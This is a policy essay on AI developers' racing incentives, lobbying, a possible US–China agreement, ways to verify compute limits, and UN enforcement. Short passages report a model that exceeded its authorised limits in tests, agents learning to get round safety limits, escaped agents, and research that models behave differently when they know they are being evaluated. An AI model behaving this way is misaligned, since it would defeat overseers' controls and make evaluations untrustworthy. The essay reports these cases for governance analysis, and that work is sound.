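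Companies A and B face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns more by moving fast, whatever the other does. If B is cautious, A earns 5 by moving fast and 3 by being cautious. If B moves fast, A earns 1 by moving fast and nothing by being cautious. B faces the same choice, so both move fast and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both were cautious.

Now suppose a regulator penalizes speed. If its rival is cautious, company A earns 2 more by moving fast than by being cautious. An expected penalty of 2, allowing for the chance of escaping it, cancels that advantage, and a higher one makes caution the better choice. If the rival moves fast, an expected penalty of 1 is enough to cancel the advantage. If both companies face an expected penalty of more than 2, caution is the best choice for both, and each earns 3 without paying any fines.

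A penalty of 1.5 is too small to stop A from choosing speed when B is cautious, because A earns 3.5 from speed and 3 from caution. But when B is fast, A now prefers caution, because speed would lose it 0.5. One company would probably race while the other held back, and each would try to be the one that races.

If only A faces the penalty, A becomes cautious and B stays fast, so A earns nothing and B earns 5. A is then worse off than with no rule, and the race continues with B in the lead. A would therefore fight a rule that bound only A, but it might lobby for the same rule if it also bound B, since A's profit would rise from 1 to 3.

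The table leaves out accidents. If accidents cost a company that moves fast an average of 2 in lawsuits and lost customers, they work like a penalty of 2. But most of the harm from a cyberattack by AI agents falls on other people, and a company that counts only its own losses will ignore that harm unless a court makes it pay. A company may also suffer from a rival's accident, because a disaster at one laboratory could make the public distrust all of them.

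A reputation for safety can also be worth money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If caution brought a company enough extra talent and sales, no penalty would be needed to make it cautious. But his evidence is his own experience of hiring, and the blogger Zvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

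Real developers also choose again with every model, so they can respond to each other's restraint, as governments sometimes do. There are more than two developers, and a rule that bound OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, Meta or DeepSeek would have much the same effect as the penalty on A alone.

### Pausing without a law

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 fits the pattern in the table. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company far ahead can stop for a while and still be first, but one that is level with its rivals risks ending up like the cautious company that earns nothing.

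After the summer's incidents, though, developers slowed down several times without any law requiring it. OpenAI paused some of its training twice. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

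Amodei described the six-week delay as "very substantial". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), his reason is that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up about half of its lead. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects have continued and will make up some of the lost time, so Anthropic would probably lose less than that.

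OpenAI's pauses fit the table fairly well, since the company already faced investigations and possible lawsuits, which amount to an expected penalty for moving fast. The pauses were also short. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after the report that it had shelved GPT-6.1, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

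Fear of punishment explains Anthropic's delay less well. Its competitors had not stopped, and no authority had asked it to stop. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at spotting misuse. But it had just released one of the strongest models on the market, so it chose a moment when waiting would do its business relatively little harm.

### What the companies have asked for

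OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published three days later, warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and worsen AI's risks. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He wanted governments to seek similar coordination with authoritarian states.

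Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this lets others check what the company does but does not slow it down. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law, so Amodei wanted the US government to grant an exemption. A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid that problem and make it harder for one company to break the agreement once the others had slowed down.

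In his second essay, in November, Amodei asked for such a law. According to UA.News, it would require companies to assess risks before they train a model and before they use it internally, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research on future models. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research. We would expect this difference from the table, because a company can accept a longer delay when its rivals have to wait too.

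On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* by Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Meta's delay shows that a company can postpone a launch on its own, but not that every company would. Meta also trails the leading developers, so a rule that slowed every developer could keep it behind. If a rule slowed only models that advance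 the frontier, Meta could catch up while the leaders waited.

Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would make misuse by customers less likely, but it would do little to slow the race between developers, since a developer could keep using the withheld model to build the next one.

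### Political money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 campaign. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
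| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the aims and the spending on Bores come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. Bores is a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. He lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the spending against Bores may have helped send another supporter of regulation to Washington.

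Scripps News reports that half of Public First's money came from Anthropic, which would be about $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the money not be used on elections. That gift may still help campaigns, because it can pay for other work and leave more of the other donors' money for elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million.

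Meta has concentrated on state politics. It planned to put $20 million into a California super PAC and $45 million into another committee for state contests, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates" (2026).

Leading the Future copied the strategy of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily in 2024 against candidates who opposed its aims. Leading the Future's advertisements covered issues such as immigration and the economy and often didn't mention AI. The strategy worked less well than it had for cryptocurrency. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, and most of the Republicans they supported lost. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly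 not working.

The spending may still influence legislators it didn't target. A state senator who watched the campaign against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and nobody outside the senator's office would know why.

Brockman's donations are compatible with OpenAI's call for mandatory rules if the national rules replace stricter state ones. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that would do this, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Amodei, by contrast, wants a federal law that mainly sets a minimum and lets states go further in most areas. A developer that asks for "federal regulation" may therefore want either more or fewer rules than it has now.

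### What investors want

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest in history. Investors who pay that much expect fast growth. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive called for slower progress.

Anthropic would also have to keep paying its bills during a pause. Its commitments, mostly for computing power, are roughly $100 billion a year, or more than $11 billion every six weeks. Most of that need not be wasted during a short delay, because the same computers can serve customers. If a delay lasted a year, customers might leave for a newer model, and Anthropic would still owe the money.

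*Are we slowing down AI progress?*, by the asset manager Invesco, treats a real slowdown as a threat to demand for computing power. But Invesco doubts that the laboratories are serious about slowing down and expects the worry to pass quickly. If most investors agree, share prices reflect an expectation that developers will keep going at nearly full speed. A long pause would then shock investors, which would give the developers' managers another reason to avoid one.

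Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. This gives its managers some protection, but it doesn't prevent unhappy shareholders from selling.

Some investors might welcome industry-wide rules. In the table, the two companies earn 6 between them if both are cautious, 5 if one races and 2 if both race. A fund with equal stakes in both would want both to be cautious, while an investor who owned only one would want that one to race. Many large funds own shares in several AI companies, so they have less to gain from an all-out race than a founder does.

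### Concern, rivalry or protection from newcomers

Companies that ask for rules may be worried about the technology, want to hold back their rivals, want to keep newcomers out, or have several of these motives at once. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw Amodei's September essay as marketing before a share offering, while others saw it as a proposal that was nowhere near enough. In the table, a company would support a rule that bound everyone whether it cared a great deal about safety or not at all.

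One complaint is that binding rules shut out newcomers, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a large company as for a small one. If audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year, a company like Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with sales of $50 million would pay 40%. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that regulation for companies that can afford large legal teams lets those companies write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. He also complains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, talks a lot about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could shut it down. China's Global Times accused Amodei of wanting "regulatory monopolies".

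The complaint that leading developers want rules in order to keep out competitors doesn't fit the rules under discussion very well. The American state laws put most of their duties on large companies, and according to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should spare smaller companies that don't work at the frontier. A new competitor would have to meet the rules only once it had grown, and by then it would be spending far more on computing power than on legal costs. Amodei's waiting period would also apply to whichever developer was ahead, which is a strange choice for a leader trying to protect its position. The complaint would be stronger against a licence that every developer needed before training a model.

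The evidence that developers want to hold back rivals is stronger. Zvi reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips and export controls aimed at China. He has security reasons for this, but the bills would also make a domestic speed limit on AI development less harmful to Anthropic, because Chinese competitors could not catch up as easily. His timing is harder to interpret. He writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Anthropic was also well behind OpenAI then, and a slowdown might have kept it behind.

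Amodei's position on lawsuits points more towards sincere concern. He says that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed AI legislation. A company that mainly wanted protection would instead ask for a law that shielded it from lawsuits if it complied.

Other parts of Anthropic's record are less flattering. According to Zvi, it wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. He also says Anthropic and OpenAI have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. That may be a sensible precaution, but it lets the companies decide what the evaluators see.

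Companies' responses to particular bills are more revealing than an essay. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, and a month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to soften the AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required large developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes, and said that such rules should be federal. Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but only after legislators had made some of the changes it wanted, including weaker enforcement before any harm occurred. It endorsed SB 53 the following year. Both companies have tried to weaken binding rules, though Anthropic has been more willing to accept them.

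Outsiders can infer much less from donations. Anthropic's $40 million is about 0.1% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, a small price for influence over a law that could affect its whole business, whatever its motive. A long delay costs far more. Amodei has said he will extend the current one if Anthropic's security work is not good enough by January. If he extends it while Google and OpenAI keep training, rivalry and protection will be poor explanations for his conduct. If Anthropic resumes on schedule, outsiders will need its evaluators' findings to tell whether the security work was finished.

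The bills expected in Congress in 2027 will provide another test of companies' motives, especially if their lobbyists contradict what their chief executives say in public. A company that wants to bind its rivals should insist on strict checks for everyone and lose interest if the final bill leaves a competitor out. One that wants protection from newcomers should favour expensive licences and oppose exemptions for small firms. One worried mainly about safety should support a bill even if it costs the company more than it costs its rivals, and even after the company loses its lead.

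## Could a bilateral agreement, above all between the United States and China, bind developers?

An agreement between the United States and China could bind developers only through each country's own laws. By 4 December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not published any rule that developers must follow. Each government had enough power over its own companies to enforce a stricter deal, but neither could yet reliably check whether the other was complying.

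### From a treaty to a company

A treaty creates duties between governments. If the United States promised China to limit the size of training runs and OpenAI exceeded the limit, China could complain to the US government but would have no claim against OpenAI. To bind OpenAI, the United States would need a domestic law imposing the limit on companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, requires its members to extend its ban to people and companies on their territory. Congress did so in 1998 with a law that also lets international inspectors into private chemical plants.

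A US president can make a formal treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, which is 67 if all vote. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that American courts can't enforce many treaties until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The president can instead ask both chambers to approve an agreement as ordinary legislation, which needs the usual 60 votes in the Senate. If Trump had negotiated the deal himself, he would presumably not veto that legislation, so Democrats would need only a few Republican senators to pass it.

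A president can also sign an agreement alone, but can then bind companies only as far as existing statutes allow. Export controls can stop a developer from supplying a model to foreigners. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could probably restore the reporting requirement without Congress, but using the Defense Production Act or export control law to limit training within the United States would be much harder.

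China's leaders face fewer obstacles. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and the Communist Party controls the committee. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow rules on content and training data. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration.

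Those rules exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, much as the EU's AI Act excludes testing before release. Beijing would therefore need a new rule to cover training and internal use, but it could impose one quickly, and a Chinese developer could hardly expect to continue a training run against a direct order. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling more than $34 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to begin.

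However, outsiders would see little of how Beijing used this power. Anyone in China can read California's complaint against OpenAI, but a private instruction from a Chinese official to a Chinese laboratory may leave no public trace. So although China has more control over its developers, the United States would find it harder to tell whether China was using that control to keep the agreement.

### What the two governments have agreed

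American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

Under Trump, the subject moved into the trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead those negotiations, held the first session of a new AI dialogue in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

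Trump and Xi met in Washington that week and again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. After each meeting, the two governments described the results separately. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the official Chinese account of the November meeting.

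| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI | AI Dialogue |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | Bessent: a person must be involved in any major military action | AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of military limits |
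| Safety rules, after Shenzhen | Trump: the two countries will set "joint guardrails" | The two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks |

The two accounts of September differ mainly in vocabulary, and China's foreign ministry said it respected the American term. The differences after Shenzhen are larger. Bessent described the understanding on military AI in a television interview, but no written statement released after the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. As of late November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It also concerns military uses of AI, so it would affect only developers that sell to the military.

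Trump's position is unclear. Before the September summit he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. At APEC he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A day later he announced the joint guardrails, without explaining what they would require or when the two countries would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Perhaps he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a bargain with Xi. Xi has been more consistent in asking for human control, but he hasn't publicly accepted a limit on any Chinese developer.

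It is unclear whether the promised November session took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported on 21 November that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). As of 4 December, neither government appears to have announced that it had happened. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia.

The planned agenda came closer to developers' work than the summits had. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese state-media account proposed that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how fast and in what detail (World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*). In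 an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Exchanging best practices creates no obligations, but a shared answer to that question could become a legal duty in both countries.

Even the warning channel depends on domestic law, because a government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about. No federal law requires American developers to report incidents, and the reports required by California go to a state office. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required ordinary network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, but it is unclear whether those rules would cover an agent that escaped from a test and did its damage abroad. Washington and Beijing could make the channel much more useful by requiring their own developers to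 report such escapes.

### How quickly cheating must come to light

Two governments considering restraint face the same problem as the two racing developers. With the same invented payoffs, each government earns 3 per period if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a government that secretly lets its developers race while the other holds back earns 5. But governments deal with each other repeatedly, so each can threaten to race permanently if it catches the other cheating.

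Whether the threat works depends on how much a government cares about the future. The discount factor, *δ*, measures this. If *δ* is 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next period is worth 2.7 now. Suppose cheating goes unseen for *k* periods. The cheater earns 5 in each of them and 1 in every later period, so the weighted average of its payoffs is 5(1 − *δ*ᵏ) + 1 × *δ*ᵏ. An honest government earns 3 throughout. Restraint therefore holds only when

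3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*ᵏ) + *δ*ᵏ,

which simplifies to

*δ*ᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Periods before detection (*k*) | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |

For the deal to hold, a government must give at least half of its concern to what happens after it gets caught. If it values each year's payoffs at 70% of the previous year's, the other side has about 23 months to detect a breach. If there is also a 50% chance each year that the payoffs stop, because one country has won the race or a new leader has abandoned the deal, the yearly factor falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and the other side has about eight months.

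An agreement that rests on two leaders' friendship has a low discount factor of this kind, because it may end when one of them leaves office. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would have no problems while the two of them were in charge, but Trump has two years left in office (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). A treaty backed by domestic law would be more likely to outlast him.

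The model assumes that every reported breach is real. If inspectors wrongly reported a breach, both countries would resume the race needlessly. Real agreements therefore need time for investigation and milder first responses, though both make cheating somewhat more attractive.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement could most easily start with computing hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and few factories can make the best ones. The two countries could keep a joint register of chips and let inspectors count them. Existing chip controls have a poor record, though. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. China also makes its own chips,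 so inspectors would need access to its factories.

A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Chinese companies can rent American chips in data centres abroad, and the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chips that reported their location and use would help, but China distrusts them. In July 2025 its Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a "backdoor".

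Large data centres are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI tracks them with satellite images, building permits and company statements, and estimates their power from details such as the cooling equipment. By a rough calculation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 29 days and draw about 140 megawatts, including cooling. This assumes that each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that the run uses 40% of that capacity. With 10,000 chips, the run would take nine and a half months but draw only about 14 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre might use. Newer chips would need less time. A developer could make a secret run harder to spot by using fewer chips, but inspectors would then have months to find it.

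Inspectors can tell from power use that chips are running, but not what they are computing. To check a training run, they could ask the developer to save copies of the model at intervals, then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches and compare the results. They would have to do this without taking away the model or its training data. In much of the newest training, a model also produces many answers and learns from the best ones, which looks a lot like serving customers.

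A limit on computation would also have to fall over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to an eighth of that after two years to have the same effect.

Evaluations address governments' worries more directly than chip counts do, because they measure what a model can do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 without needing China's permission, because anyone could download them. China has no equivalent access to the weights of closed American models, and neither government can test a model that the other country's developers keep for internal use unless it obtains access. Evaluation results are also less reliable than a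 chip count. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, so a model might behave well only during inspections.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods to check compliance. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat several methods at once. But engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment.

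How much inspection an agreement needs depends on its aim. Scher and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a US–China agreement to prevent superintelligence. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of New York's threshold for a frontier model. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which can fit in two servers. A rule that covered only the largest training runs would be far easier to check, but it would miss smaller runs that used better methods.

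### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a useful comparison because it placed foreign inspectors at factories, including a private one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 by mid-1991. Soviet inspectors were stationed outside a plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the company Hercules, and American inspectors monitored a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia.

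The Soviet Union still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the Americans X-rayed missile containers leaving Votkinsk, which let them tell the two apart without dismantling a missile. AI inspectors would need a similar test that confirms one fact about a training run and reveals little else.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to the United States, Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile in about 2008. American officials raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. If we treat each year as a period and count from the first test to the public accusation, *k* is 6, and restraint would have required a discount factor of about 0.89. The treaty worked well while inspectors were on site and failed after they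 left, though relations between the two countries had also worsened for other reasons.

AI is harder to control than these missiles were. A missile is large and has no civilian use, while a hospital may depend on the same chips that a developer uses for training. A company can also copy a finished model in hours, so destroying one copy achieves little.

### Rivalry and shared danger

The case against a deal is that both governments want to win. Trump said after Shenzhen that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If a government cares only about its lead, it gains nothing from mutual restraint, because the gap stays the same whether both hold back or both race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing then each score 0, while cheating still scores 5. The condition becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ 1, which no government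 that discounts the future can meet.

American policy partly fits that description. Bessent says US laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. China has little reason to accept a freeze that keeps it in second place. Global Times makes the same objection to three-way nuclear talks, calling them unfair while China's arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

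The trade dispute makes trust harder to build. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, analysts expect Beijing to respond to further US restrictions with its own and think Trump is less able to keep promises since the midterm elections. Sky News Arabia reports that American officials warned companies in late November that they could lose their assets in China under new Chinese rules if they obeyed US export controls. A company with business in both countries may already be unable to comply with both governments' rules.

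Chips could still be part of a bargain. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September, so Washington could offer chips in exchange for inspections and stop deliveries after a breach. But according to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they can already buy under licence, so older chips may not be enough, and better ones would make a secret training run easier.

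Supporters of a deal point out that both countries would suffer from some of the same accidents. Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). Suppose such dangers reduce each country's payoff when both race by an average of 2 per period, to −1. The condition falls to *δ*ᵏ ≥ 2/6, or 0.33. If detection takes four periods, restraint then requires a discount factor of 0.76 instead of 0.84. Fear of an accident can therefore make up for somewhat slower inspections, provided both governments believe in the danger. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other no more than Washington and Beijing do now, and they still signed the INF Treaty.

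The rivalry argument is strongest against limits on how capable models may become, because those limits decide who leads. It is much weaker against a duty to report escaped agents or to keep models from helping anyone make biological weapons, because neither country gains much of a lead by breaking such a rule. In September, Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that governments start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and later add ways to verify each other's commitments. To bind developers to such a ban, Congress would have to pass a law and the Chinese government would have to issue a rule. American officials could then test Chinese models that anyone can download. China would probably want similar access to American models, which US developers already hesitate to give to evaluators they have chosen themselves.

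## What could the UN and other international bodies enforce?

No UN body can fine an AI developer, inspect its laboratories or take its models off the market. The Security Council can bind governments, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. Other international efforts rely on promises or would work through national regulators, and the United States has none for frontier AI. Some older agreements affected non-members by making trade or port entry depend on following common rules. A group of countries could try the same with AI models even if the United States stayed out.

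### What each UN organ can do

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, can set up new bodies and decide the UN's budget, but its resolutions on a subject like AI are only recommendations. In August 2025 it created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* called this the biggest effort yet to rein in AI, after three international summits that had produced only non-binding pledges.

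The Panel's 40 experts review evidence about AI, but the Panel has no right to demand documents or test a model. On 21 September 2026 it published a brief on the loss of human control, which Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* summarises. The Panel took the Hugging Face breach as a sign that agents may learn to recognise their developers' safety limits and get round them. It recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power. Developers would restrict the tools agents can use, record their actions and keep a way to cut them off.

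The Panel can only publish those recommendations, whereas a regulator could make them conditions for a licence. The Panel also depends on volunteers for information about what happens inside laboratories. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has encouraged experts from frontier developers to engage with it, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

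The Global Dialogue lets governments compare their policies. Its chairs summarise the discussion, and no government has to act on the summary.

Only the Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member. Once it decides that something threatens international peace, it can order economic sanctions or require governments to pass laws. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The Council can also act against companies through member governments, as its sanctions on North Korea do by obliging every member to freeze the assets of named trading firms and banks. In principle it could do the same to an AI developer, but the United States would surely veto a resolution against OpenAI, and China would surely veto one against DeepSeek.

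Resolution 1540, which the Council passed unanimously in 2004, is a more useful precedent. It requires every government to make it illegal for terrorists and other non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require governments to make developers test whether their models help people build biological weapons, which would fit the ban Amodei has proposed. The five permanent members might agree to that, because none of them wants terrorists to have such weapons. But Resolution 1540 sets no penalty for governments that fail to pass the required laws, and many governments took years to pass them. The permanent members would also be much less likely to agree to a rule that slowed their own leading developers.

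### The 20-country statement and the Security Council briefing

The most ambitious proposal of September 2026 came from outside the Security Council. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models reach certain levels of capability.

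Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed the statement, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day later. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at first. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement isn't binding and creates no agency, thresholds or testing regime. Anything it calls "mandatory" would therefore need a separate law.

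Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's inspectors visit nuclear sites in countries that have accepted inspections by treaty. The agency can report a breach but can't punish one. Its board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. An AI agency on this model could help detect breaches, but any of the Council's five permanent members could still veto sanctions.

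It would also take a long time to build. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but the treaty that requires most countries to accept its inspections took effect only in 1970. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objected that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, would rather have the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws, with prison for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The group is probably right that negotiations would take years, but governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate, and the AI Act does not provide for prison sentences.

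President Trump rejected what he called "a globalist scheme to control" AI at the General Assembly on 22 September, and said the United States would watch the technology closely through its Justice Department (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

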